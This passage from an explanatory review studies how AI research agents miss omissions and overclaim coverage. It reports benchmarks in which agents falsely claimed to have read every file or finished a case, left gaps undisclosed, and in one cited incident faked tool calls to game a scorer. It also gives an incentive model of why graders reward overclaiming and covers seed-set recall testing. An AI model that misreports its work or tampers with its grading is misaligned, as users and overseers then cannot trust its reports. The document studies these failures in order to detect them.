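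The vague question "is anything missing?" has now become a series of specific ones, such as "does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" The researchers also tested a single prompt, used with extended reasoning, that tells a model to list the facts and check them. An automatic optimiser had written this prompt, arriving at much the same method by a different route.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged | Cost per note |
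|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | $0.036 |
| List and checks in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| List and checks in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

Both methods are clear improvements, but they still miss most omissions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes have an omission. The separate steps would flag about 25 of those and 24 correct notes, so roughly half the flags would be right. The single prompt would flag about 37 notes with omissions and 56 correct ones, so 40% of its flags would be right. It catches more omissions at a tenth of the price, but it returns only a score, so someone has to reread the note to find what is missing.

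The separate verdicts seem to matter more than the list. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its result on pairs of notes rose from 0.57 to 0.63. With a separate verdict on each fact, it was 0.79. Averaging the verdicts loses much of the benefit, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. On one set of notes, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the omissions, while an average of the same verdicts caught 7.6% with equally few false alarms. Similarly, a report can skip one vital subquestion and still get a good average score.

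The list also has to be the right length. Another method checked about 62 facts per consultation, including many that no doctor would write down, and it flagged 98.7% of the correct notes.

Both methods rarely detect that a fact is missing from its proper place when the text still mentions it in passing elsewhere. The separate steps caught none of 57 such cases, and the single prompt caught four. A research report could have the same fault if it mentions a contrary trial in its background section but leaves it out of the conclusion. Checking only whether the report mentions the trial would miss this omission.

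Checking for expected facts doesn't reveal invented ones, because all the expected facts can still be present when an invented one is added. The separate steps scored only 0.66 on added or altered facts, compared with 0.98 for the single prompt. A reviewer who uses the separate steps still needs to check whether the statements are true.

These results call for some caution because the researchers work for a company that sells evaluation tools, and they built the flawed notes in much the same way the procedure checks them, by listing facts and removing one. But the 62-fact recipe used its own prompts and also did well at telling flawed notes from their correct versions, scoring 0.82 on omissions, so the similarity probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. A physician on the research team also reviewed ten notes on which the procedure and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing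 which had given which verdict, and sided with the procedure every time.

The thresholds didn't carry over to real notes from three commercial scribes. The separate steps flagged 51.7% of the notes with a known omission and 22.4% of those where an earlier review had found no problem. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier review missed. After the researchers adjusted its threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% and 5.2%. Anyone using the method on a new kind of document will have to set the threshold again.

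### Why this is harder for a literature review

A clinical note can be checked against a transcript, which contains everything the note could properly record about the conversation. Listing the facts in the transcript only requires reading it, and models do this well. When the researchers compared a model's lists with lists people had written for the same consultations, the model had recovered 646 of 650 facts. For a literature review, the equivalent list would contain every relevant paper and its findings. Nobody has that list, and compiling it is the agent's task.

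A model asked to list from memory what a survey should include is unlikely to produce a complete list. Chen and colleagues had each model list the members of a set ten times, pooled its answers, and asked it to remove the wrong ones. The pooled answers contained at most 55% of the correct items, and the final lists were no better overall than a single attempt. These models had no search tools, but using search to write the list would amount to doing a second survey.

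Reviewers can check for gaps against a published review on the same question, if one exists, but that review will probably have gaps too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports an AI audit of 98 clinical notes that two public collections provide as examples of correct notes. The audit found at least one important discrepancy with the transcript in every note. In the larger collection, more than half of all discrepancies, including minor ones, were missing facts.

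An agent's search record can partly replace a transcript when checking for omissions of material the agent has already retrieved. A checker can list the main findings of every page the agent opened, then look for each one in the report. It can also review the search results the agent rejected. How much these checks would recover depends on how much of the missing material the agent had retrieved. Elicit had retrieved only 27% of the studies it left out in the early 2025 test, whereas GPT-5.4, writing in a single pass, had received about 84% of the articles missing from its reports.

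Rechecking rejected records also produces false alarms. In the invented example, 40 of the 10,000 unread records are relevant. A checker that found all 40 but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would return about 140 records, 100 of them irrelevant. Someone could sort through 140 abstracts in a little over an hour, so the recheck may be worthwhile for an important question. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the checker would return about 540 records.

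To find papers that the agent never retrieved, a reviewer needs to run another search. A list of subquestions can help the reviewer notice that a report has nothing on side effects, but not that a section on side effects lacks its most important trial. Suppose the agent's search found 60 of 100 relevant papers. If a second search also finds 60% of the relevant papers, and its misses are unrelated to those of the first, it will find 24 of the 40 papers missing from the report. Both searches will miss the other 16, and probably more in practice, since two searches tend to miss the same obscure papers.

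## Why agents present partial coverage as complete

In tests from 2026, agents that had covered only part of their material usually either didn't mention the gap or claimed to have covered everything. One likely cause is that graders, like other reviewers, seldom notice gaps, so training can reward a report that sounds complete over one that admits a gap.

### The incentive to overclaim

Suppose a grader scores an agent's reports from 0 to 1 during training, and the agent has done only part of a task. Admitting the gap lowers the score by *d*. A false claim of full coverage lowers it by *L* if the grader catches it, which happens with probability *q*. On average, overclaiming scores better than admitting the gap whenever

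*q* × *L* < *d*

Suppose the penalty is *d* = 0.10 for admitting a gap and *L* = 0.50 for a false claim that the grader catches. Overclaiming then has the lower expected penalty whenever *q*, the chance of being caught, is below 0.20. If the grader catches one false claim in ten, the expected penalty for overclaiming is 0.05, half the penalty for admitting the gap. If the grader catches three in ten, the expected penalty rises to 0.15, and admitting the gap becomes the better choice.

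Harsher penalties can't fully make up for poor detection, because a report can lose at most its whole score (*L* ≤ 1). With *d* at 0.10, overclaiming would still raise the expected score at any *q* below 0.10, even if the grader gave zero to every report in which it caught a false claim.

False alarms weaken the deterrent further. If the grader wrongly takes *L* off a share *f* of honest reports, overclaiming scores better whenever (*q* − *f*) × *L* < *d*. The best ordinary judge of clinical notes had a detection rate of 8.3% and a false-alarm rate of 6.5%. At those rates, false claims would lose only (0.083 − 0.065) × 0.50 = 0.009 more to these deductions, on average, than honest reports would. That is less than a tenth of *d*, the score lost by an admission. This is only a rough illustration, because that judge was looking for missing facts, not false claims about coverage.

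An agent that doesn't mention the gap is probably even less likely to be caught than one that claims completeness, because its report contains no false sentence. Doing the remaining work would take many more steps on a long task than on a short one, while claiming completeness takes one sentence however long the task is.

This model describes training pressure, not necessarily the agent's intent. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earned high scores, so an agent can learn to overclaim without estimating *q*, planning to deceive anyone or even noticing the gap in its coverage.

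### Files that agents claimed to have read

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured overclaiming with OverclaimBench, a benchmark that gives agents five file-review tasks and compares each final report with the record of what the agent opened. The tasks were a security audit and an infrastructure review (100 files each), a check on whether a payments service was ready for release (221 files), a review of 240 mathematical proofs, and a work plan for a software team based on 519 documents. The researchers planted one to four defects in each collection. They also asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review, which gave it an obvious place to disclose a gap.

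The test for reading a file was lenient, requiring only that one line unique to the file appear in the output of one of the agent's tools. Every collection also fit in each proprietary model's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so lack of room doesn't explain why those models left files unread.

Across 1,140 runs of twelve models, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 (67.9%). Claude Opus 4.8 classified the reports from these incomplete runs. In 52.8% of the reports the agent claimed full coverage, in 27.5% it did not disclose the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted the gap.

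| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed full coverage | Left the gap undisclosed | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
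| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Gemini has only 40 runs because it refused the three tasks that involved code.

Some of the false claims were extreme. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported reading all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 left 46 of the payments service's 221 modules unopened but wrote that it had read all 221, "not a sample". GPT-5.6 Terra's omission was subtler. It accurately reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but did not say that it had never opened 85 of them. In another run, Opus 5 disclosed what it had left unread. It listed how many proofs it had read in each folder and called the 113 unread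 ones in the largest folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

The overall rate of misleading reports (80.4% of incomplete runs) is more reliable than its division into false claims and undisclosed gaps. When Smyth and colleagues had the judge classify each report eight times, its eight answers agreed for 91.1% of reports, and most disagreements were about whether the agent had claimed full coverage or only implied it. The rates shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general, because the researchers built demanding collections after simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaims. They also developed the tasks mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models.

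### What the false claims concealed

The planted defects show whether the unread files mattered.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 | 32.4% |
| Left the gap undisclosed | 273 of 650 | 42.0% |
| Falsely claimed full coverage | 720 of 1,237 | 58.2% |
| Admitted the gap | 367 of 478 | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Skipping files explains most of the difference, and the claim itself doesn't cause the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full, but only 1.8% of the others.

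Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to spot. Admitting a gap doesn't improve the review, but it lets the user know that the unread files may contain defects. A user who reads that the agent covered all 221 modules has no reason to look further.

In 17.8% of the runs where the agent touched every file, it still read fewer than half of the lines.

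### Handing the reading to subagents

An agent can divide a large task among subagents, which are copies of the agent that each work on a part and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested this in 1,200 further runs with the three Claude and three GPT models. They required subagents in half the runs and prohibited them in the other half.

| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
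| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Incomplete runs that claimed full coverage | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Incomplete runs that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegating to subagents made the reviews better and reduced the number of misleading reports from about 276 to 183. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent hardly ever admitted it, and the number of admissions fell from about 66 to 12. This change came from the Claude models, since more than 90% of the GPT models' incomplete reviews were misleading with or without subagents.

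A lead agent may not know what its subagents skipped. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. If a research agent sends one subagent to each subquestion, the lead agent would need each subagent's search record as well as its summary to see what was skipped.

### From a folder to the open literature

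OverclaimBench's results apply best to claims about a known set of material, because its agents can list a folder and count the files, while nobody can list all the relevant literature on a question. Suppose the agent in the invented example opened only 35 of the 60 papers it cites and relied on abstracts for the rest. If it writes that it read all 60 in full, its search record shows that the claim is false, as in OverclaimBench. The same is true if it claims to have screened the 10,000 records it never read.

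A claim to have covered all the relevant literature is harder to check. Here, the 10,000 unread records would contradict it. But if the agent had read every record its searches returned and still missed relevant papers, the claim would still be false, and no one could tell from the agent's log. An agent is therefore less likely to be caught overclaiming in an open search, which should strengthen its incentive to do so. It also knows less about what it has missed, so more of its false claims may be honest mistakes. For these reasons, the OverclaimBench rates could be too high or too low for literature surveys.

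Some evidence suggests that agents misjudge their coverage in open searches too. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents that shop in online stores designed to steer their choices. The agents often said they had searched enough, whether or not they had found the best product. On a set of tasks that required a deep search, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times, each time stopping on the first of 88 pages of results and buying an acceptable but inferior product. Looking for the best product is different from surveying a field, but in both cases an agent's statement that it has searched enough is poor evidence that it has.

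### Unfinished cases

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests agents on tasks where they can't see everything that remains to be done, which makes it more like an open search. Its 47 simulated cases are based on the work of real patient advocates. In one, the agent must get a patient a new walker by finding out which health plan pays, getting a prescription and placing the order. Fourteen models attempted each case three times, for 1,974 runs.

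Agents left required work undone in 1,053 runs. In 71% of these, the agent declared the case finished, while only 219 runs reached the limit of 150 actions. Reviewers also labeled the agents' closing summaries. Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from unfinished runs. The share of these claims that were false ranged from 12% for Claude Opus 5 to 70% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

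This 32% isn't comparable with OverclaimBench's 52.8%, because the 32% is a share of completion claims and the 52.8% is a share of incomplete runs. Clear false claims occurred in about 22% of the 1,053 incomplete runs. That lower figure may partly reflect stricter counting, since the researchers set aside another 34% of the summaries for mixing finished and open work. The summaries were also difficult to label, and the first two reviewers' agreement was only moderate, at 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

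Some of these agents may not have known anything was missing. They had a running file of facts, documents and past actions, but no list of required outcomes. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that passed every check rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. These figures measure success rather than honesty about gaps, but they suggest that the two models mainly had trouble finding out what they had to do.

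### Conditions that search agents didn't check

A search agent can also treat a question as settled before it has checked every part of it. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this illusory completion in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*. They collected 215 questions whose answers had to satisfy at least three separate conditions. A model read each agent's record and noted, for each condition, whether the search results supported it and whether the agent believed it was satisfied. An answer was underverified if the results contradicted or did not support at least one condition. A human check found this method 93% accurate.

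Ko and colleagues found four patterns behind underverified answers. An agent might assert that a condition held without evidence, overlook a result that contradicted it, repeat fruitless searches and give up, or never address the condition. In the invented example, an agent that never looked for side effects would show the last pattern.

The researchers then tried a tracker that showed the agent, after each step, which conditions the search results had supported.

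| Agent | Correct answers | Underverified answers |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct (gpt-oss-120b) | 39.1% | 76.3% |
| ReAct, made to search longer | 41.3% | 52.9% |
| ReAct with the tracker | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% | 52.1% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch with the tracker | 58.9% | 51.4% |

ReAct is a simple setup in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The tracker helped it a lot, which suggests that the model had often lost track of what it hadn't checked. Making the model search longer reduced underverified answers almost as much, but took about 27 extra turns and barely improved accuracy.

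The tracker hardly helped Tongyi DeepResearch, a model trained specifically for long searches. The model may already have kept track of most conditions, in which case its remaining underverified answers had another cause. Alternatively, its tracker, which ran on a smaller model, may have made more mistakes.

More training didn't remove every pattern of error. Among three agents trained by reinforcement learning (which rewards successful runs), the stronger ones made fewer unsupported assertions and ignored fewer conditions, but overlooked contrary results more often. Tongyi DeepResearch made unsupported assertions in 20% of cases, compared with 7% for ReAct with the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

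### What the developers report

By 2026, AI companies were themselves testing for false completion claims and reporting them in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and known faults. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

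Claude models have become much more candid on one such test, in which a model summarises a coding session with failed tests and unfinished features. Digital Applied (2026), citing the Fable 5 card, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz also describes that model as clearly more honest in agentic work.

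Yet Fable 5 claimed full coverage in 74% of its incomplete OverclaimBench runs. The two results are compatible if the model reports failures that appear in its record but doesn't mention work it never did. A failed test produces an error message, but an unopened file adds nothing to the record. Reviewers find false statements more easily than gaps for the same reason. The tests also differ in that the summary task consists entirely of giving an accurate account of the session, whereas in OverclaimBench that account is a few lines at the end of a long review.

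Newer models aren't always more candid. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions, which suggests the models could recognise the obstacles but didn't mention them by default. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on deception in coding and on a broken search tool.

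Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false. This finding concerns requested falsehoods, so it provides little evidence about unprompted claims of completeness.

### Training models to admit failure

OpenAI has tried to correct false completion claims through training. According to Smyth and colleagues, its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, and OpenAI attributed them to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, according to its August 2025 GPT-5 system card.

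Later models still misreported their coverage. In OverclaimBench, the three GPT-5.6 models claimed full coverage in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and admitted the gap in 6.4%. The three Claude models did both more often, claiming full coverage in 65.1% and admitting the gap in 27.0%. The training may have made explicit false claims rarer without making admissions common, but the benchmark can't show this because it includes no OpenAI model from before the training.

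The type of task may have limited what the training achieved. When a task is impossible, the best possible answer is to admit it, so a grader can give the admission full marks and *d* is zero or even negative. Every OverclaimBench task was feasible, and admitting incomplete work on a feasible task gives a grader a reason to lower the score. A model could therefore learn to report a broken tool without learning to report that it skipped 80 files.

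### Explanations for overclaiming

The most direct explanation is that graders see only the final text. If they can't tell whether the agent did the work, they may reward a confident false claim and mark down an honest admission of partial coverage. OpenAI's account of o3 supports this explanation and carries some weight because OpenAI could inspect its own training. Smyth and colleagues also cite research in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without making them correspondingly more accurate.

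AI graders don't solve the problem. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that claimed success when the state of the system showed otherwise. Five AI graders were tested with five kinds of prompt on customer-service tasks, and none scored above 0.65 at separating false from genuine success, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. False claims made up 45–48% of failures in tasks where only the agent could act, but 3% in a telecom setting where the user could act too. Agents may be more careful when the user can see the result, or the user's replies may tell them that something hasn't worked.

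Agents sometimes change their behavior based on what a grader can see. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents that expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts tested ways to tamper with them, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Those agents were trying to game a hacking test, so the incident is weak evidence about how agents behave in ordinary literature reviews.

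Overclaiming could also arise through goal misgeneralisation, without a grader rewarding a false claim. If the training tasks are short enough for the model to finish every time, always reporting that the work is done earns the same score as reporting it only when it is true. The difference appears only on a longer task, when the model stops early and still reports that it has finished.

This would explain why, in OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed full coverage about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. In a separate check, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a planted error. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and certified that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The model seems to have described the proof it expected, and it could describe its own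 review in the same way.

The simplest explanation is that agents lose track of what they have done, though this probably doesn't explain every case. Ko and colleagues' results with their tracker support it, as does models' general difficulty noticing what is absent from a text. Unclear tool output, such as a listing cut short without warning, can make tracking harder. But an agent that has opened one proof of 240 is unlikely to have lost count. If poor tracking were the main cause, more capable models should overclaim less, yet Smyth and colleagues found no such effect in either the Claude or the GPT family. They tested only three models in each, so they could have missed a modest effect.

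Keeping track may not be enough if the agent doesn't act on what it knows. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested agents whose source of information kept failing. Three small models were shown a running count but didn't use it to decide when to stop. Agents reminded of their budget answered at about the eighth action when allowed eight and at about the sixteenth when allowed sixteen, with no gain in success. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a finding that search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before gathering sufficient evidence in 76.5% of the runs evaluated. Zyskind's experiment on unstudied research questions showed a similar gap between what models judged and what they reported.

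Losing track of what was read probably explains some of the small gaps, especially when subagents do the reading, but not the extreme cases. Text-only grading has the best direct support, though this comes mainly from one developer's account of one model. The causes can also combine. For example, an agent may be unsure how many files it opened, and training may have made it likely to write "all of them."

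### How to tell the explanations apart

Experiments could separate these explanations because they predict different results.

| Experiment | Loss of track | Graders rewarded false claims | Claims and work always matched in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the agent a list of unopened files before it writes | Admits the gap | Often still overclaims | Often still overclaims |
| Also tell it that a grader will read its log | Little further change | May overclaim less | Little further change |
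| Train a model only on tasks it always finishes, then test it on long ones | No increase in overclaiming | No increase in overclaiming | Overclaims more |

Both versions of the second experiment need to include the list of unopened files. Otherwise, mentioning the log might simply prompt the agent to check it. If nothing changes in that experiment, graders could still be the cause, since rewards for false claims could create a habit that no longer depends on who is reading.

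An agent that has merely lost count should sometimes make the opposite error and report that it skipped files it had opened. OverclaimBench can't detect this, because it labels every run that opened all the files as complete without examining what the agent claimed.

Developers could also search their training records for reports that scored well despite falsely claiming to be complete. If such reports were common, the graders probably caused the overclaiming. If they were rare and models overclaimed anyway, the more likely cause would be that the training tasks were too easy to distinguish models that did the work from models that only claimed to. Outside researchers generally can't check this for proprietary models, but they could for an open-weight model they train themselves.

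## Testing a search against papers already known to be relevant

A reader can test an agent's claim of full coverage by checking whether its report includes papers already known to be relevant. These papers form a seed set, and the share of them that the agent finds is its relative recall. An agent that misses 6 of 20 seed papers has almost certainly missed others outside the set. Librarians use this test mainly on search strings, the combinations of keywords they enter in a database, but it also works on a finished report.

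### The procedure

Lagisz and colleagues describe the test for a single database. Adapted to an agent, it has five steps.

1. Collect the seeds before the search, from several kinds of source, such as earlier reviews, experts' recommendations, citation links and personal files. Avoid the databases the agent will search, since any seed found there is a paper that a search of them can find. Ask an expert whether the set represents the whole topic.
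2. Look up each seed in the agent's database by its identifier, or by title if that fails. Set aside any seed that the database doesn't hold.
3. Run the search.
4. Divide the number of seeds found by the number available.
5. Work out why the search missed each of the others.

The second step separates seeds the query missed from seeds the database doesn't hold. Counting the absent seeds as misses would make a good query look bad. The reader still lacks those papers, though, so a test of a finished report should give the figure both with and without them. If many seeds are absent, the agent needs another database.

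Suppose a doctor has 20 seeds for the question about the medical treatment, the database holds all of them, and the agent's report cites 14. The relative recall is 14/20, or 70%. The report cites 60 relevant papers, so the estimated total is

60 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 86

The test therefore suggests that about 26 relevant papers are missing, when in fact 40 are.

The doctor then looks for the six missed seeds in the search log and finds them all among the 10,000 results that the agent never read. The searches had returned every seed, a relative recall of 100%, so the agent should read further down its results. If the six had been absent from the results, the doctor would have compared their titles and abstracts with the agent's queries to see which words the queries lacked. Some misses have no practical remedy, and Lagisz and colleagues recommend reporting those as a limitation of the search.

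### How precise the estimate is

Twenty seeds are a small sample, so the 70% needs an interval. The Wilson interval suits small samples. If *p* is the share of seeds found, *n* is the number of seeds and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If the agent finds 14 of 20 papers known to be relevant, the confidence interval for the share of relevant papers it finds is about 48% to 85%, and the estimated total could be from 70 to 125 papers. Even if the agent had found all 20 known papers, the interval would start at 84%.

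| Seeds found | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% |
| 35 of 50 | 56% to 81% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |

Sampson, Zhang and colleagues (2006), in *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard*, suggest using about 100 seeds, which would give a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points if true recall is 90%. Lagisz and colleagues say nobody has established the best number, and the studies they cite used between 15 and 1,347. A narrow topic may not have 100 relevant papers. If too few are known, reviewers can estimate recall without seeds from the overlap between separate searches.

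### Why the result is usually too high

The interval accounts only for chance variation in which papers became seeds. It assumes that the seeds are no easier to find than other relevant papers, but people build seed sets from papers they have heard of, which tend to be easier for a search to find.

Suppose 40 of the 100 relevant papers are well known, and the agent finds 34 of them (85%) but only 26 of the other 60 (43%). If the seed set has 13 well-known papers and 7 lesser-known ones, the agent should find about

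13 × 0.85 + 7 × 0.43 ≈ 14

or 70%. A representative set would have 8 well-known papers and 12 lesser-known ones, of which the agent should find about 12, or 60%. Luck can produce the same error. A random draw of 20 from the 100 papers would include 14 or more that the agent had found about one time in five, so a single test can't show whether its result is too high because of bias or luck.

Adding more seeds of the same kind doesn't remove the bias. In a larger literature, an agent with a true recall of 60% might find 70 of 100 mostly well-known seeds. The interval would run from 60.4% to 78.1%, which just excludes the true 60%.

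It helps more to score the two groups separately. If the agent found 11 of the 13 well-known seeds and 3 of the 7 others, the estimated total would be

34 ÷ (11/13) + 26 ÷ (3/7) ≈ 40 + 61 = 101

This estimate is so close to 100 only because the example uses convenient numbers. The interval for 3 of 7 is 16% to 75%, so a real estimate would be very rough unless the set contained many lesser-known papers.

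Sampson and colleagues warn that relative recall can in theory be high while true recall is close to zero. This could happen if the same large body of work were missing from every source of seeds.

### The method's record

Sampson and colleagues used relative recall to test three search filters for finding randomised trials in MEDLINE, a large medical database. A search filter is a ready-made string for picking out one type of study. Their seeds were the 2,014 trials that 105 Cochrane reviews had included. MEDLINE held 1,456 of these, or 72%. The broadest filter retrieved 98% of those 1,456, and the two narrower ones retrieved 94% and 91%.

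The broadest filter found only 71% of all 2,014 trials, and the limits of the database caused far more of the misses than the filter did. Results also varied between reviews, with the broadest filter finding every available trial for 86 of them but missing ten for another.

These results are probably a little high. The test included only reviews that had used a version of the same filter in their own searches, so the filter had helped to find some of the seeds. The reviews typically searched five databases, and most also checked reference lists, which limits this bias. A filter for study type is also easier to get right than the words for a topic, because an agent has to choose new topic words for each question.

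*Validation of an interprofessional education search strategy in PubMed* (Carlson, Nachman and colleagues, 2024) tested searches for papers on training students from different health professions together. The researchers took 296 papers from 13 systematic reviews and kept the 267 that were in PubMed.

| Search | Seeds found | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, by phrase | 71.5% | 5,200 |
| Narrow, by words in the title | 82.7% | 6,555 |
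| Broad | 95.1% | 55,791 |

The broad search found about 33 more seeds than the title search and returned some 49,000 more records, roughly 1,500 for each additional seed. It still missed 13 papers. Some had no abstract, and others used none of the field's usual terms in the title or abstract, so Carlson and colleagues concluded that no keyword search of this kind could capture them. The recall figures may again be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same seeds to choose the three best of 12 searches and to calculate their recall.

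The test takes little effort, since many databases let a user combine a search with a list of the known papers' identifiers and see the overlap. But researchers hardly ever report doing it. Lagisz and colleagues examined 100 systematic reviews from many disciplines and 100 protocols for Cochrane reviews, all published in 2022. Only one review and one protocol mentioned such a test. Information specialists had taken part in 78 of the Cochrane protocols, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain this. Some teams may have run the test without reporting it, but readers still usually can't tell what share of the relevant literature a published review's search would find. This matters because many tests of AI agents treat such reviews as the reference set.

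### Searches tuned on their own seeds

*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) describes a search that missed about one known paper in seven, even after several rounds of development. The paper reviews 186 papers on whether language models can replace specialised machine learning models. To audit the review's coverage, Rezaee wrote a search of a preprint database and a computer science publications database, then checked how many of the review's own papers it would find. One early version was too narrow to recover the older papers on model design, and another returned about 865,000 records. The final version returned 126,244 records and matched 145 of the 169 papers that had an abstract to test (85.8%).

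Most of the 24 missed papers were either foundational papers on model design, whose abstracts don't mention language models, or papers that didn't use the field's standard terms. Both groups had entered the review through citation links. Another 17 papers had no abstract to test. If those are also counted as misses, the search's recall was 78%.

Even the 85.8% is probably too high, because Rezaee had revised the search whenever it missed papers from this same list. A search developed this way will retrieve a larger share of the listed papers than of relevant papers nobody has found yet.

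Before looking at any results for a review of AI-written code, Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, fixed a list of 32 papers already known to be relevant and set a target of finding 85% of them. The first search found 22, or 69%. Several of the missed papers were about repairing or optimising code and never used the phrase "code generation", while others wrote "code LM" instead of "LLM". After Kadam added more terms, the search found 30 of the 32, or 94%.

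Kadam calls the 94% figure optimistic, because some of the new terms came from the missed seeds. As a check, Kadam looked through 21 journals and conferences for papers whose titles matched the search's terms for models and tasks. The search had found 55 of the 71 relevant ones, a recall of 77%. With numbers this small, part of the difference between 94% and 77% could be chance. But the check considered only papers with matching titles, so recall may be lower still for papers that describe their subject in other words.

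The seed score also overstates recall when an agent revises its report using the seeds it missed. If the doctor gives the agent the six missed seeds and it adds them to the report, its score on the seed set rises to 100%. But the report then cites only 66 of the 100 relevant papers, so its true recall has risen from 60% to just 66%. The doctor needs new seeds to test the revised report.

### Using the references of published surveys

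The reference list of a published survey is a convenient source of papers known to be relevant. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, used 16 surveys to check their collections of papers in four areas of AI research. They had built each collection from 20 to 22 landmark papers, papers that cited them, and everything that at least two of those citing papers had cited. A language model screened the surveys' references by title and kept 2,019 that belonged to one of the areas. The collections held 89.1% of these.

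In code generation, the collection held 92.9% of the 718 references, while one made by filtering a database for the keyword "code generation" held only 17.8%. The keyword filter is a weak baseline, since a careful searcher would use more than one keyword, but it shows how much of a field's literature a search for the field's name can miss.

The 89.1% probably overstates how well the collections cover each field, because every seed was a paper that a survey had cited, and the researchers built the collections by following citations. Some of those citations may have come from the surveys themselves. A survey that cites a landmark paper is one of the citing papers, so each of its references needs only one more citation to be included. Coverage was lowest, at 79.0%, in research automation, where the surveys cited the most papers from 2026, and papers that new often have no citations yet.

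Using a reference list without screening it can make recall look too low instead. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, a language model rated only 51% of the references in 250 computer science papers as at least moderately relevant to the citing paper's topic, compared with 86% to 88% of the papers in same-length lists from the best automatic rankings. Human authors were also 2.5 times as likely as those rankings to cite themselves or a direct collaborator. The model saw only each reference's title and abstract, so it may have missed good reasons for some citations. If the doctor's 20 seeds came with 20 irrelevant references from the same list, an agent that found 14 of the seeds and none of the irrelevant references would score 35% instead of 70%.

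### What is different when an agent searches

A search string returns only papers that match it. An agent can find the seed papers (those already known to be relevant) in three other ways, each of which raises its test score without making it better at finding unknown papers.

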